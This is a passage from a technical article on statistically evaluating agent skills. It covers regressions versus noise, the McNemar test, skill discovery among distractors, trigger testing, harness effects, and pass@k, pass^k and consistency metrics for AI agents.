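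The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' advice to keep skills short and few. The lift was 18.0 points for tasks with one skill, 19.0 for those with two or three, and 10.1 for those with four or more. It was only 0.7 points for tasks with the longest instructions, but there were just five of them. More importantly, these comparisons are between different tasks, so pairing each task's runs with and without the skill doesn't rule out differences between the tasks as the cause. Tasks that need many skills may be harder to help with. A fair test would run the same tasks with a short and a long version of the same skill.

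There are few results on newer models. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate was 3.6 points above Opus 4.7's without skills, but only 1.0 point above it with skills. This could mean that newer models need skills less, but GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate of all without skills and still gained 15.8 points with them in the same harness.

Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra's performance with and without skills, though only with text skills and questions that need no tools. On 160 questions covering 20 skills, always loading the skill raised the pass rate from 81.9% to 91.3%. On 240 new questions covering 12 other skills, the pass rate rose only from 82.1% to 84.6%. It rose 10 points on the logic questions but fell 12.5 points on the medical calculations, from 73 of 80 correct to 63. The model was already very good at those calculations, so the skills could improve its score only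 slightly but could lower it a lot.

### Splitting lift into gains and regressions

Tank and Nama break the average down into results for individual tasks. Besides the 392 spreadsheet tasks, they used 94 questions from OfficeQA-Pro, where agents must find and combine figures from long US Treasury documents. An answer counts as correct if it is within about 1% of the true value. Three configurations attempted all 486 tasks under four conditions (no skills and each of the three skill libraries), which makes 486 × 4 × 3 = 5,832 runs.

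When an agent runs a task once in each condition, there are four possible outcomes. It can pass both times or fail both times, and in those cases the skill made no visible difference. If it fails without the skill and passes with it, the task is a gain. If it passes without the skill and fails with it, the task is a regression. Lift then depends only on the tasks that changed:

lift = (gains − regressions) ÷ number of tasks

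Tank and Nama counted 553 gains and 324 regressions across 18 comparisons, which covered three libraries, three configurations and two benchmarks. The regressions cancelled 59% of the gains, a loss they call the "regression tax". Each comparison had between 2 and 41 regressions. The ratio of regressions to gains was similar on both benchmarks, with 122 gains and 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and 431 gains and 243 regressions on the spreadsheets.

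These totals count some tasks more than once because Tank and Nama compare all three libraries with the same no-skill run. If an agent passed a difficult task by luck in that run but failed it with each library, the totals would include three regressions for that task.

Tank and Nama first ran the agents without skills, extracted recurring mistakes from the trajectories, and gave those mistakes to the tools that wrote the skills. They then tested the skills on the same benchmarks. This gave the skill libraries an advantage, because a skill that targets mistakes from the test tasks should improve results more on those tasks than on new ones.

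Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on the Treasury questions show what the split adds. Without skills, it passed 72.3% of the 94 questions.

| Source of skill library | Gains | Regressions | Lift (points) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 to 15.5 | 0.039 |
| Tank and Nama | 11 | 4 | 7.4 | −0.5 to 15.4 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 7 | 5.3 | −3.7 to 14.3 | 0.359 |

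The OpenAI library fixed the most questions but had the smallest lift, because it also broke the most. Anthropic's library fixed the fewest but had the largest lift. On the spreadsheet tasks, by contrast, the best libraries often fixed more and broke fewer.

### Testing whether the gains outnumber the regressions by chance

The p-values in the table come from the exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. The test ignores tasks that had the same result in both runs. If the skill has no effect, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a regression, so the test treats each change as a fair coin toss.

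With Anthropic's library, 12 questions changed and only 2 were regressions. If each change were a coin toss between improvement and regression, there would be 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences, and 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them would have that few regressions. The probability of two or fewer regressions is therefore 79 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.019. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to p = 0.039.

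With OpenAI's library, 19 questions changed, and 7 of those were regressions. Nineteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. The two p-values differ mostly because OpenAI's library had more regressions, since the gains are nearly equal. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's library is better than OpenAI's, which would require comparing them directly.

A p-value of 0.039 is also weaker evidence when it is one of 18, because chance alone could easily produce one p-value under 0.05 in that many tests. Tank and Nama therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 18 = 0.0028. Five of the 18 comparisons had p-values under 0.05, but only three pass the stricter threshold, and Anthropic's library on the Treasury questions is not among them.

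All three comparisons that pass are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where the libraries raised the pass rate from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%. Tank and Nama's own library, one of the three, produced 66 gains and 19 regressions. These increases are too large to dismiss as luck, but they are not independent confirmations because all three comparisons use the same no-skill run.

Because the correction is strict, the tests may well have missed effects from the other 15 libraries. With only 94 tasks, the confidence interval for OpenAI's library on the Treasury questions includes both a loss of 3.7 points and a gain of 14.3, so the library could be useful or slightly harmful.

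### Regressions that no skill caused

Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task, which makes their count of regressions much less informative than it looks. An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. If it passes in the no-skill run and fails in the with-skill run, the failure counts as a regression.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a skill does nothing at all. For any one task, the chance of passing without the skill and then failing with it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance of failing first and then passing is the same. On average, the evaluator will see:

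- 64 tasks that pass both times
- 16 gains
- 16 regressions
- 4 tasks that fail both times

The lift is correctly zero, but the 16 regressions look like harm caused by the skill. An evaluator who reads the 16 failed trajectories for an explanation will probably find one in some of them, because the agent will have done something different in the run that failed.

Noise of this kind adds equally to gains and regressions, so it doesn't bias the lift, and the McNemar test allows for it. But it inflates the regression tax. If the benchmark had ten more tasks that the agent always fails without the skill and always passes with it, the evaluator would expect 26 gains and 16 regressions. Regressions would then seem to cancel 62% of the gains, close to Tank and Nama's 59%, even though the skill never made the agent fail.

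Single runs can't show how many of their 324 regressions are false. An average pass rate of 80% could also come from 80 tasks that the agent always passes and 20 that it always fails, in which case chance would produce no regressions. On the spreadsheets, the agents passed about 66% of tasks without skills. If every task had that same chance of passing, a skill with no effect would produce around 88 regressions in each comparison (392 × 0.66 × 0.34). If the agents always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, such a skill would produce none. The actual counts, from 16 to 41, are well inside that range.

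In one configuration, chance seems a serious explanation for the differences between runs with and without skills. When GPT-5.4-mini worked on the spreadsheets in Codex, it opened a skill file on no more than 1% of tasks, yet there were 88 gains and 73 regressions across the three libraries. Tank and Nama believe that the skills' descriptions, which stay in the context, changed some of these results without the agent opening the skill. That may be true, but two runs without skills could also differ this much. Tank and Nama didn't compare two such runs, and they say they have no estimate of the variation between runs.

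The missing control takes little compute compared with the rest of the experiment. An evaluator can run the no-skill condition twice and count the apparent gains and regressions between the two sets of runs. If the second set shows 25 regressions against the first, then 25 regressions with a skill are not evidence that the skill does harm.

Guo and colleagues rechecked some of the cases where a skill appeared to do harm. For each of 199 questions, they gave GPT-5.6 Terra a plausible but wrong skill, which was the best match from a text search that excluded the right one. The pass rate fell from 81.4% to 78.4%, with 6 gains and 12 regressions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.238). They then ran each of the 12 regressions twice more with the skill and twice more without it. The model still did worse with the skill in only 6 of the 12.

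Even the confirmed half is somewhat uncertain. If a question has a 50% chance of success in both conditions, two new runs with the skill will do worse than two without it 31% of the time. Guo and colleagues also re-ran only the regressions, so they could not find harms that the first runs had missed, and they warn against treating 6 out of 199 as the true rate of lasting harm. The one-half figure also doesn't carry over to Tank and Nama's agents, which worked through many steps with tools, while Guo and colleagues' model only answered questions. An evaluator who wants a usable count of regressions should also re-run the tasks that improved and a sample of those that didn't change.

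## Testing the skill under the conditions in which it will be used

In most of the comparisons so far, someone had chosen the right skill for the agent. An ordinary user may have dozens of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to the request and perhaps none that fits it. The improvement measured in a benchmark carries over to that user only if the agent finds the right skill, opens it, and can apply it to a task the skill's author didn't anticipate.

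### From a supplied skill to a search

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much of the lift survives as these difficulties accumulate. They collected 34,198 public skills from two online directories, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates and malformed entries. They then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each of six conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

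| Condition | Pass rate | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must load all the curated skills | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Only curated skills installed, agent chooses | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| Distracting skills added, agent chooses | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

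Adding distractors caused the largest drop, 7.7 points, even though every curated skill was still installed. The distractors brought the total to only five skills, but they came from a search for the task at hand, so they probably looked relevant. Claude opened all the curated skills in 49% of runs without distractors and in 31% with them.

Performance fell another 3.4 points when the agent had to search for skills. The agent could search by keyword and by meaning, inspect the candidates and try again before settling on five skills. Claude's five included 65.5% of a task's curated skills on average, so it could not open about a third of them. A single search by meaning, using the task description as the query, found 47.0%, and repeated keyword searches found 26.6%.

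The other two models lost the benefit of skills at different points. Kimi K2.5 passed about as often when it chose which skills to load (38.9%) as when it had to load them all (38.5%), and it still passed 33.5% of the time when it had to search for them. When the curated skills were removed, its pass rate fell to 19.8%, below its 21.8% without any skills. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B fell earlier, from 41.2% with forced loading to 31.6% with free choice. With the curated skills removed, it passed 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.5% without any skills.

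Liu and colleagues infer that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, while stronger models are better at ignoring them. The last condition is weak evidence for this. Each condition had 252 runs per model, so Kimi's shortfall is about five runs, Qwen's about two, and Claude's remaining lift about eight, and any of these could be chance. Claude also opened a skill in only 16% of its runs in the last condition, so its pass rate would have been close to the no-skill figure whatever the skills contained. The loss of nearly all the lift is much better supported, because it is large in all three models.

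How much this matters for SkillsBench depends on how closely its skills fit its tasks. Liu and colleagues point to a task about counting flood days at river stations. They consider its three skills close to a solution guide, because the skills cover how to download the water levels, the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and the code for counting the days. Li and colleagues ban skills that contain the solution, but a permitted skill can still fit one task far better than anything a user would find in a marketplace.

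### Repairing skills before use

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss with query-specific refinement. Before the scored attempt, the agent reads the task, studies the skills it has found, tries a solution and judges its own work without access to the grader. It then writes new skills from the parts that seemed useful. When the collection included the curated skills, refinement raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude's pass rate did not improve (38.4% before, 37.9% after).

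They also tried the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found, and 65.5% after refining them. Some of that last increase may come from the practice attempt, which the agent without skills didn't get. A fair control would let that agent practise too and write notes for itself.

A skill's author can't refine it for a task that nobody has set yet. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which a model improves each skill on its own, using practice requests it invents. This raised Claude's pass rate only from 40.1% to 42.0% when the collection included the curated skills, and lowered it by a percentage point when it didn't.

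### Whether discovery is the bottleneck

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck. Agents opened at least one of the task's skills in about 73% of all with-skill runs in SkillsBench. The rate ranged from 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands to 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because SkillsBench tests agents only when every installed skill belongs to the task. In that condition the two studies agree fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 opened a skill in 62% of Liu and colleagues' runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 68% of Li and colleagues', both in Claude Code. SkillsBench also counts a run as soon as the agent opens one skill, even if the task comes with three. Its result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has to pick the right skill from many.

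*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gives some reason to think that crowding matters less than Liu and colleagues suggest. It put the right skill for each SkillsBench task into pools of 5 to 100 skills. When agents had to name the useful skills without doing the task, their score fell from 70.0% in the smallest pools to 63.7% in the largest, but success on the tasks themselves changed little. However, even the smallest pools contained distractors, so the experiment didn't test the step from no distractors to a few, where Claude lost the most, and a handful of similar skills may cause most of the loss.

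### Filtering what the agent sees

If irrelevant skills distract an agent, hiding them should help. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate agent to search the skill library before the main agent started. The search agent read the skill files, not just their descriptions, and gave the main agent a small selection with a short usage guide.

They tested this on the 30 hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using two skill libraries that their system had written from agents' trajectories. One library grew during the test, and the other came from earlier tasks. For each task, they compared the pass rates with and without skills. They reported the increases and decreases separately, each averaged over all the tasks.

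| Library | What the main agent saw | Gains (points) | Losses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew during the test | Whole library | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| Grew during the test | Filtered selection | +6.0 | −6.0 |
| Came from earlier tasks | Whole library | +11.3 | −3.3 |
| Came from earlier tasks | Filtered selection | +15.3 | −2.0 |

Filtering increased the gains and reduced the losses for both libraries. Some of this improvement may have come from the usage guide, which the agent with the whole library didn't get.

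As with Tank and Nama's regressions, chance could explain gains and losses of 6.0 points each. If 15 of the 30 tasks had a 50% chance of success on each run and the other 15 always gave the same result, comparing two sets of five runs without skills would show gains and losses of about that size. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a gain of 15.3 points and a loss of 2.0.

The net changes in the filtered rows match the paper's results for GPT-5.4 mini. On the same hard tasks, the filtered library from earlier tasks added only 2.6 points to GPT-5.2's pass rate and nothing to GPT-5.5's. With a filtered library of 10,000 curated public skills, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 72.1% to 62.1%. If that drop is real, a strong model doesn't reliably ignore skills that lower its performance.

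### Testing when a skill triggers

A description fails when the agent doesn't open the skill for a request that suits it (a missed trigger) or opens the skill for a request to which it doesn't apply (a false trigger).

Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* proposes a test for both. The skill's author writes roughly 20 realistic requests, half of which should trigger the skill, and runs each one three times with the skill installed. The trigger rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened SKILL.md. A request that should trigger the skill passes if its rate is above 0.5, and one that shouldn't passes if its rate is below 0.5.

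The negative requests should be near-misses, like the request to edit a Word document with the PDF skill installed. For a skill that analyses CSV files (plain-text tables), a near-miss could be a request to upload a file's rows to a database. *Skill-Use* (2026) warns against requests whose wording reveals the skill's steps or output format, or hints that the agent should not use the skill.

The 0.5 threshold makes the test easy to read but doesn't show how often the agent fails to open the skill when it should or opens it when it shouldn't. If an agent opens the skill in two out of three runs on every suitable request, all those requests pass, yet a user would go without the skill a third of the time. Evaluators should report the rates of missed and false triggers as well as the number of requests that passed.

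Testers need to know how often suitable requests come up. Suppose 5 requests in 100 suit a skill, and the agent opens it on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. On average, it will open the skill correctly 4.5 times and wrongly 4.75 times, so more than half of its uses are mistakes. Testers need a sample of ordinary requests to measure these rates, because a test set that is half near-misses (requests that resemble suitable ones but don't suit the skill) doesn't reflect everyday use.

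A missed trigger is not always a fault. Agent Skills notes that agents tend to consult skills only for tasks they can't easily do alone, so "read this PDF" may not trigger a PDF skill even if the skill's description is perfect. If the agent does equally well without the skill, the author should not label the request as one that should trigger it.

Authors who revise a description until it passes can fit it to the test's phrasing. Agent Skills recommends using about 60% of the requests to guide revisions and the rest to choose between versions. With 20 requests, that leaves eight for choosing, so each one changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. The winning version may have won by chance, so the guide's final step, a check on 5 to 10 fresh requests, is worth doing. Anthropic reports that its own tuning tool improved triggering for five of its six public document skills, but doesn't give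 the rates.

The pass rate is a poor substitute for measuring triggers directly. *SkillSeam* (2026) replaced clear yes-or-no trigger conditions with bland descriptions in a collection of skills. Conflicts over which skill applied rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, and the agent loaded almost four times as much skill text, but accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, or about one task. In a separate test, adding notes about when not to use each skill lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 85.7%. Agent Skills recommends such notes to fix false triggers, so skill authors should test the notes before relying on them.

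### Changing the harness

With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had pass rates about eight points lower in OpenHands than in their makers' own harnesses, while GPT-5.5's pass rate barely differed. Li and colleagues also counted how often each configuration opened a skill, and these counts help to explain the differences.

| Model | Harness | Runs that opened a skill | Pass rate, all runs | Pass rate, runs that opened a skill |
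|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54.0% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% | 67.3% | 68.4% |

Gemini's lower score in OpenHands seems to come from not opening skills often enough. It opened a skill in barely half of its runs there, but did well when it opened one. This comparison is rough, since Gemini may have opened skills mostly on easier tasks. Claude opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands and still passed less often, so a better skill description would probably not close its gap. The cause is more likely something that happens after the agent opens the skill, such as how the harness runs commands or trims a long session.

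How often an agent opens its skills depends on the tasks and the harness as well as the model. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which tested agents on finding flaws in blockchain programs, argues that the rate depends mainly on the model and little on the harness. In Codex, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, and DeepSeek's rate stayed near zero in other harnesses. But the same DeepSeek model opened skills in 69.3% of its SkillsBench runs in OpenHands, and Gemini's rate changed by 36 percentage points between harnesses.

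### Changing the task and the model

A skill written from one example may work only for that example. *Work2Skill* (2026) tested this with skills that a model wrote from recordings of people using a computer. The recordings covered 64 office and everyday tasks from the MyPCBench benchmark. Agents then used the original skills to attempt a variant of each task in the same application with different details, such as a new destination, date and seat preference for a flight booking.

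| Model | Original tasks, without → with skill | Changed tasks, without → with skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% → 48.4% | 37.5% → 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% → 50.0% | 45.3% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% → 20.3% | 12.5% → 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% → 12.5% | 6.3% → 12.5% |

The figures are the share of tasks that earned full credit. The skills helped every model on the task variants, which is better evidence of reuse than gains on the original tasks, because each skill was made from a recording of the original task. GPT-5.5's gain shrank from 25 points to 9, mainly because it scored higher without a skill on the variants than on the originals. A gain of 9.4 points is six tasks out of 64, so the differences between models mean little. The variants used the same applications as the originals, and each agent received the skill's text in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't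 show whether a skill would help in another application or whether an agent would find it.

The researchers also swapped skills between two models on the original tasks. Skills written by GPT-5.5 raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score, which includes partial credit, by 12.4 points out of 100, compared with 9.8 points from skills Qwen had written itself. Qwen's skills raised GPT-5.5's average score by only 1.1 points, but the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 earned full credit rose from 15 to 25. An evaluator should decide before the test whether partial success counts, because the two measures can lead to very different judgments of the same skill.

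### What to vary and what a score then supports

Nobody can test every combination of model, harness, skill collection and task, so an evaluator should start from the intended use. If users will load the skill by typing its name, the test should force the skill to load, and trigger rates hardly matter. If the agent will choose which skill to load, the test should include the other skills those users have installed. If the agent will search a marketplace, the test should include that search and some tasks for which no suitable skill exists.

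The best way to decide whether to install a skill is to compare how the agent performs with the user's existing collection and with the same collection plus the new skill. The tasks should include some that the existing skills already handle, because the agent may use a new skill with a broad description instead of them. The result is evidence about adding this skill to this collection, for the configuration tested and for similar tasks. If the test forces the agent to load the skill, the result supports only the narrower claim that the instructions help an agent that has them.

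From that starting point, the evaluator can change the model, the harness and the tasks one at a time. But testing each change separately doesn't always predict how a combination will perform. The harness mattered for Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly for GPT-5.5, so a team that plans to change both its model and its harness needs to test the new model and harness together.

Running the forced condition alongside the realistic one also helps the skill's author see what to fix. If a skill helps a lot when the agent has to load it but little when the agent chooses whether to load it, the description is probably the problem. If it helps little in both conditions, a better description won't make it useful.

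## Repeating runs to measure consistency

Suppose an agent has an 80% pass rate on ten tasks with either of two skills. With skill A, it always passes eight tasks and always fails the other two. With skill B, it has an 80% chance of passing each task on each run.

An evaluator can't tell the two skills apart from one run per task. Skill A gives eight passes and two failures. Skill B gives eight passes on average, and exactly eight about 30% of the time. With five runs per task, each of skill A's tasks passes every time or fails every time, while about two-thirds of skill B's tasks fail at least once, and nearly all of those also pass at least once. The same variation produces false regressions when an evaluator compares single runs with and without a skill.

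### pass@k and pass^k

While pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of a task all pass, pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. If a task has probability p of passing on a single run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the pass rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. pass@k is useful when a person or program can recognise a good result among several attempts, as with code that has a thorough set of tests. pass^k suits a job that an agent does repeatedly with nobody checking, such as filling in the same form for each new customer.

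| Measure | Skill A (eight tasks always pass, two never) | Skill B (each task passes 80% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

For skill B, pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 0.33. For skill A, eight tasks score 1 and two score 0, so the average is 0.80. The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because raising the overall pass rate to the fifth power would give 0.33 for both skills, far below skill A's actual 0.80.

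In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both measures from c passes in n runs:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. Suppose a task passes four times in five runs and k is 3. Four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40.

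Cubing the observed pass rate of 0.8, which gives 0.51, overestimates on average the chance that three new runs will all pass, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. It is equivalent to drawing three runs from the five and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same pass can be counted two or three times.

If a task has an 80% chance of passing, its true pass^3 is 0.512. Over many repeats of the five-run test, the counting formula would average 0.512 and the cubed rate 0.585, which is too high. The counting formula can still be far off in any one test, because it gives 1 for five passes, 0.40 for four, 0.10 for three and 0 for fewer. It becomes precise only when the evaluator averages it over many tasks or runs each task many more times.

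The formula also needs at least k runs, so SkillsBench's three runs per task are enough to estimate pass^3 but not pass^5.

### How often agents are inconsistent

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of programming sessions in which a language model plays the user. Each of its 16 scenarios has a neutral and a rude version of the user, making 32 test points. The team ran one agent, using the model GLM-5.1, five times on each point and checked the results with fixed programs.

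| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The agent passed 97% of the 32 points at least once in five runs (pass@5) but only 47% every time (pass^5), so half the points were unstable. The overall pass rate was 72.5%. If every point had a 72.5% chance of passing, pass^5 would be about 20%. This agent falls somewhere between skill A and skill B.

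The benchmark's overall score, which averages the program checks with five scores from model judges, hardly changed between the five rounds, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Points that went from pass to fail roughly cancelled out points that went the other way. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that the agent does the same thing each time.

The figure of one half may not be typical, because Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model whose results they expected to vary, and the simulated user's replies may vary too. Most of the researchers work for Explyt, which makes the agent they tested, though this result doesn't favor the agent.

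*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software. In ten runs per task, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness passed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. It passed roughly 42% of tasks in some runs but not others, and never passed the remaining 22%.

Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words did not make runs fully consistent in tests of three models. With the temperature set to zero and software that gives the same output however the server groups its requests, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. The average pass rates of all three stayed well above pass^3, so runs of the same task still disagreed. The desktop itself can differ slightly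 between runs, and a small early difference can change the agent's later actions. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Vague instructions also caused inconsistent results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state the success criteria, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. They could see the grader's code when they wrote the new instructions, so some of the increase may come from telling the agent what the grader checked for. Even so, when a skill gives inconsistent results, an evaluator should check whether the task has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one.

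### A score for consistent outcomes

A low pass^k can mean that the agent is erratic or that it always fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose an outcome-consistency score that is meant to capture only the first:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)², summed over all T tasks

Here p̂ is the share of a task's runs that passed. The formula comes from the variance of the results, which Rabanser and colleagues calculate by dividing by the number of runs rather than by one less (the biased variance). With passes coded as 1 and failures as 0, this variance equals p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest (0.25) when half the runs pass. Dividing by this maximum gives 4p̂(1 − p̂), and subtracting that from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)².

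With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The AgentLens results in the table above would score 0.59.

Small samples make agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs can agree by luck. Skill B's tasks, which have an 80% chance of passing, would score 0.36 after a very large number of runs but would average 0.49 after five. Tasks that pass half the time would score zero after a very large number of runs but would average 0.20 after five. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs per task.

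The scores must also come from the same formula. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that describes the same set of metrics, divides the variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of 0.25, and calculates the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs. For pass/fail results, this makes the ratio 1.25 in any five-run test with both a pass and a failure. The score is one minus this ratio, with negative values set to zero, so a task with four passes in five scores zero, as does one with three. The overall score is then the share of tasks on which every run agreed, which would be 0.50 for the AgentLens results. Rabanser and colleagues thank several readers for finding a calculation mistake in an earlier preprint, probably this one.

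Even the corrected score can mislead someone testing a skill if they don't also look at the pass rate. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score of 1. If a skill then helps it pass each task three times in five, the score falls to 0.04, although the agent has become much more useful.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on GAIA, which has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. None of the runs tested a skill, and the study used only one harness per benchmark.

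Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the airline set's original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Without the faulty tasks, pass rates rose but consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense because a wrong answer key can fail a correct agent in every run, which counts as perfect consistency.

### Actions, order and cost

Two runs can reach the same result in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with three more scores, all of which need trajectories.

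The score for consistency of actions depends on how similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs. For every pair of runs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the two sets of proportions are from their average. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs.

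Consistency of order is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. That number is divided by the length of the longer list, and the result is subtracted from 1. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits the code and writes a test in one run, but reads the file, writes the test and then edits the code in the next. The actions are the same, so the first score is 1. Matching the order takes two substitutions, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Agents in the study were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them.

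The score for consistency of resource use is e^(−r), where r is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across resources such as tokens, time and tool calls. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, r is 0.5 and the score is about 0.61. The paper says this score uses only successful runs, while Princeton says it uses all of them. This choice affects the score because a failed run may use few resources if the agent gives up early, or many if it keeps trying.

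Consistent costs help anyone with a budget, but consistent paths are not always an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent with several methods may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They suggest leaving the path scores out of the total when flexibility matters. But varying the order of actions makes an agent's work harder to audit and undo.

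A skill's instructions should determine which differences between runs count. If a skill tells the agent to back up a database before changing it, a run that changes the database first is faulty even if it passes. But a low order score is harmless for steps that the skill allows in any order, such as reading three files. An evaluator could therefore score order only for steps whose order the skill prescribes.

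### Variation between tasks and within them

An average pass rate is uncertain for two reasons. The tasks in the test are only a sample of those the agent might face, and each task's result can change from run to run. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, separate these two sources. For M tasks with N runs each,

variance of the average pass rate = (B + W/N) / M

B is the variance between tasks in their true chance of passing, p. W is the variance within a task, p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks.

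For skill A, B is 0.16 and W is zero, because every task always gives the same result. For skill B, the values are reversed. B + W is 0.16 in both cases, and in general it depends only on the average pass rate. With one run per task, N is 1 and the formula contains only this sum, so single runs can't distinguish a consistent agent from an inconsistent one.

Repeated runs reduce only the second part of the variance. With five runs of each of the ten tasks, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 12.6 percentage points for skill A and 5.7 for skill B. Skill A has the larger error even though it is more consistent, because each task either always passes or always fails. Five runs of a task therefore give no more information than one, and ten tasks are a small sample. If the question is only how the agent does on these ten tasks, skill A has no uncertainty.

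Evaluators underestimate the uncertainty in an average pass rate when they treat repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks whose chances of passing ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The average pass rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of that. The underestimate grows as the evaluator repeats the same 20 tasks more times.

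The published AgentLens counts allow the same split. The estimate of W for a task is c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)), which averages 0.128 over the 32 points. The variance of the observed pass rates is 0.100, and subtracting W/5 leaves 0.074 for B. So nearly two-thirds of the variance in a single result came from the agent (or the simulated user) behaving differently across runs of the same point.

An evaluator can also use these figures to decide how to divide a limited number of runs. With 100 runs and the same B and W, the standard error would be 4.5 points for 100 tasks run once, 5.3 for 50 tasks run twice and 7.1 for 20 tasks run five times. Spreading the runs over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the average, but only repeated runs can show which tasks are unstable. An evaluator who needs both could run every task twice and then repeat a random subset many more times.

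### How many runs a claim needs

A task that has never failed in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is just 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n.

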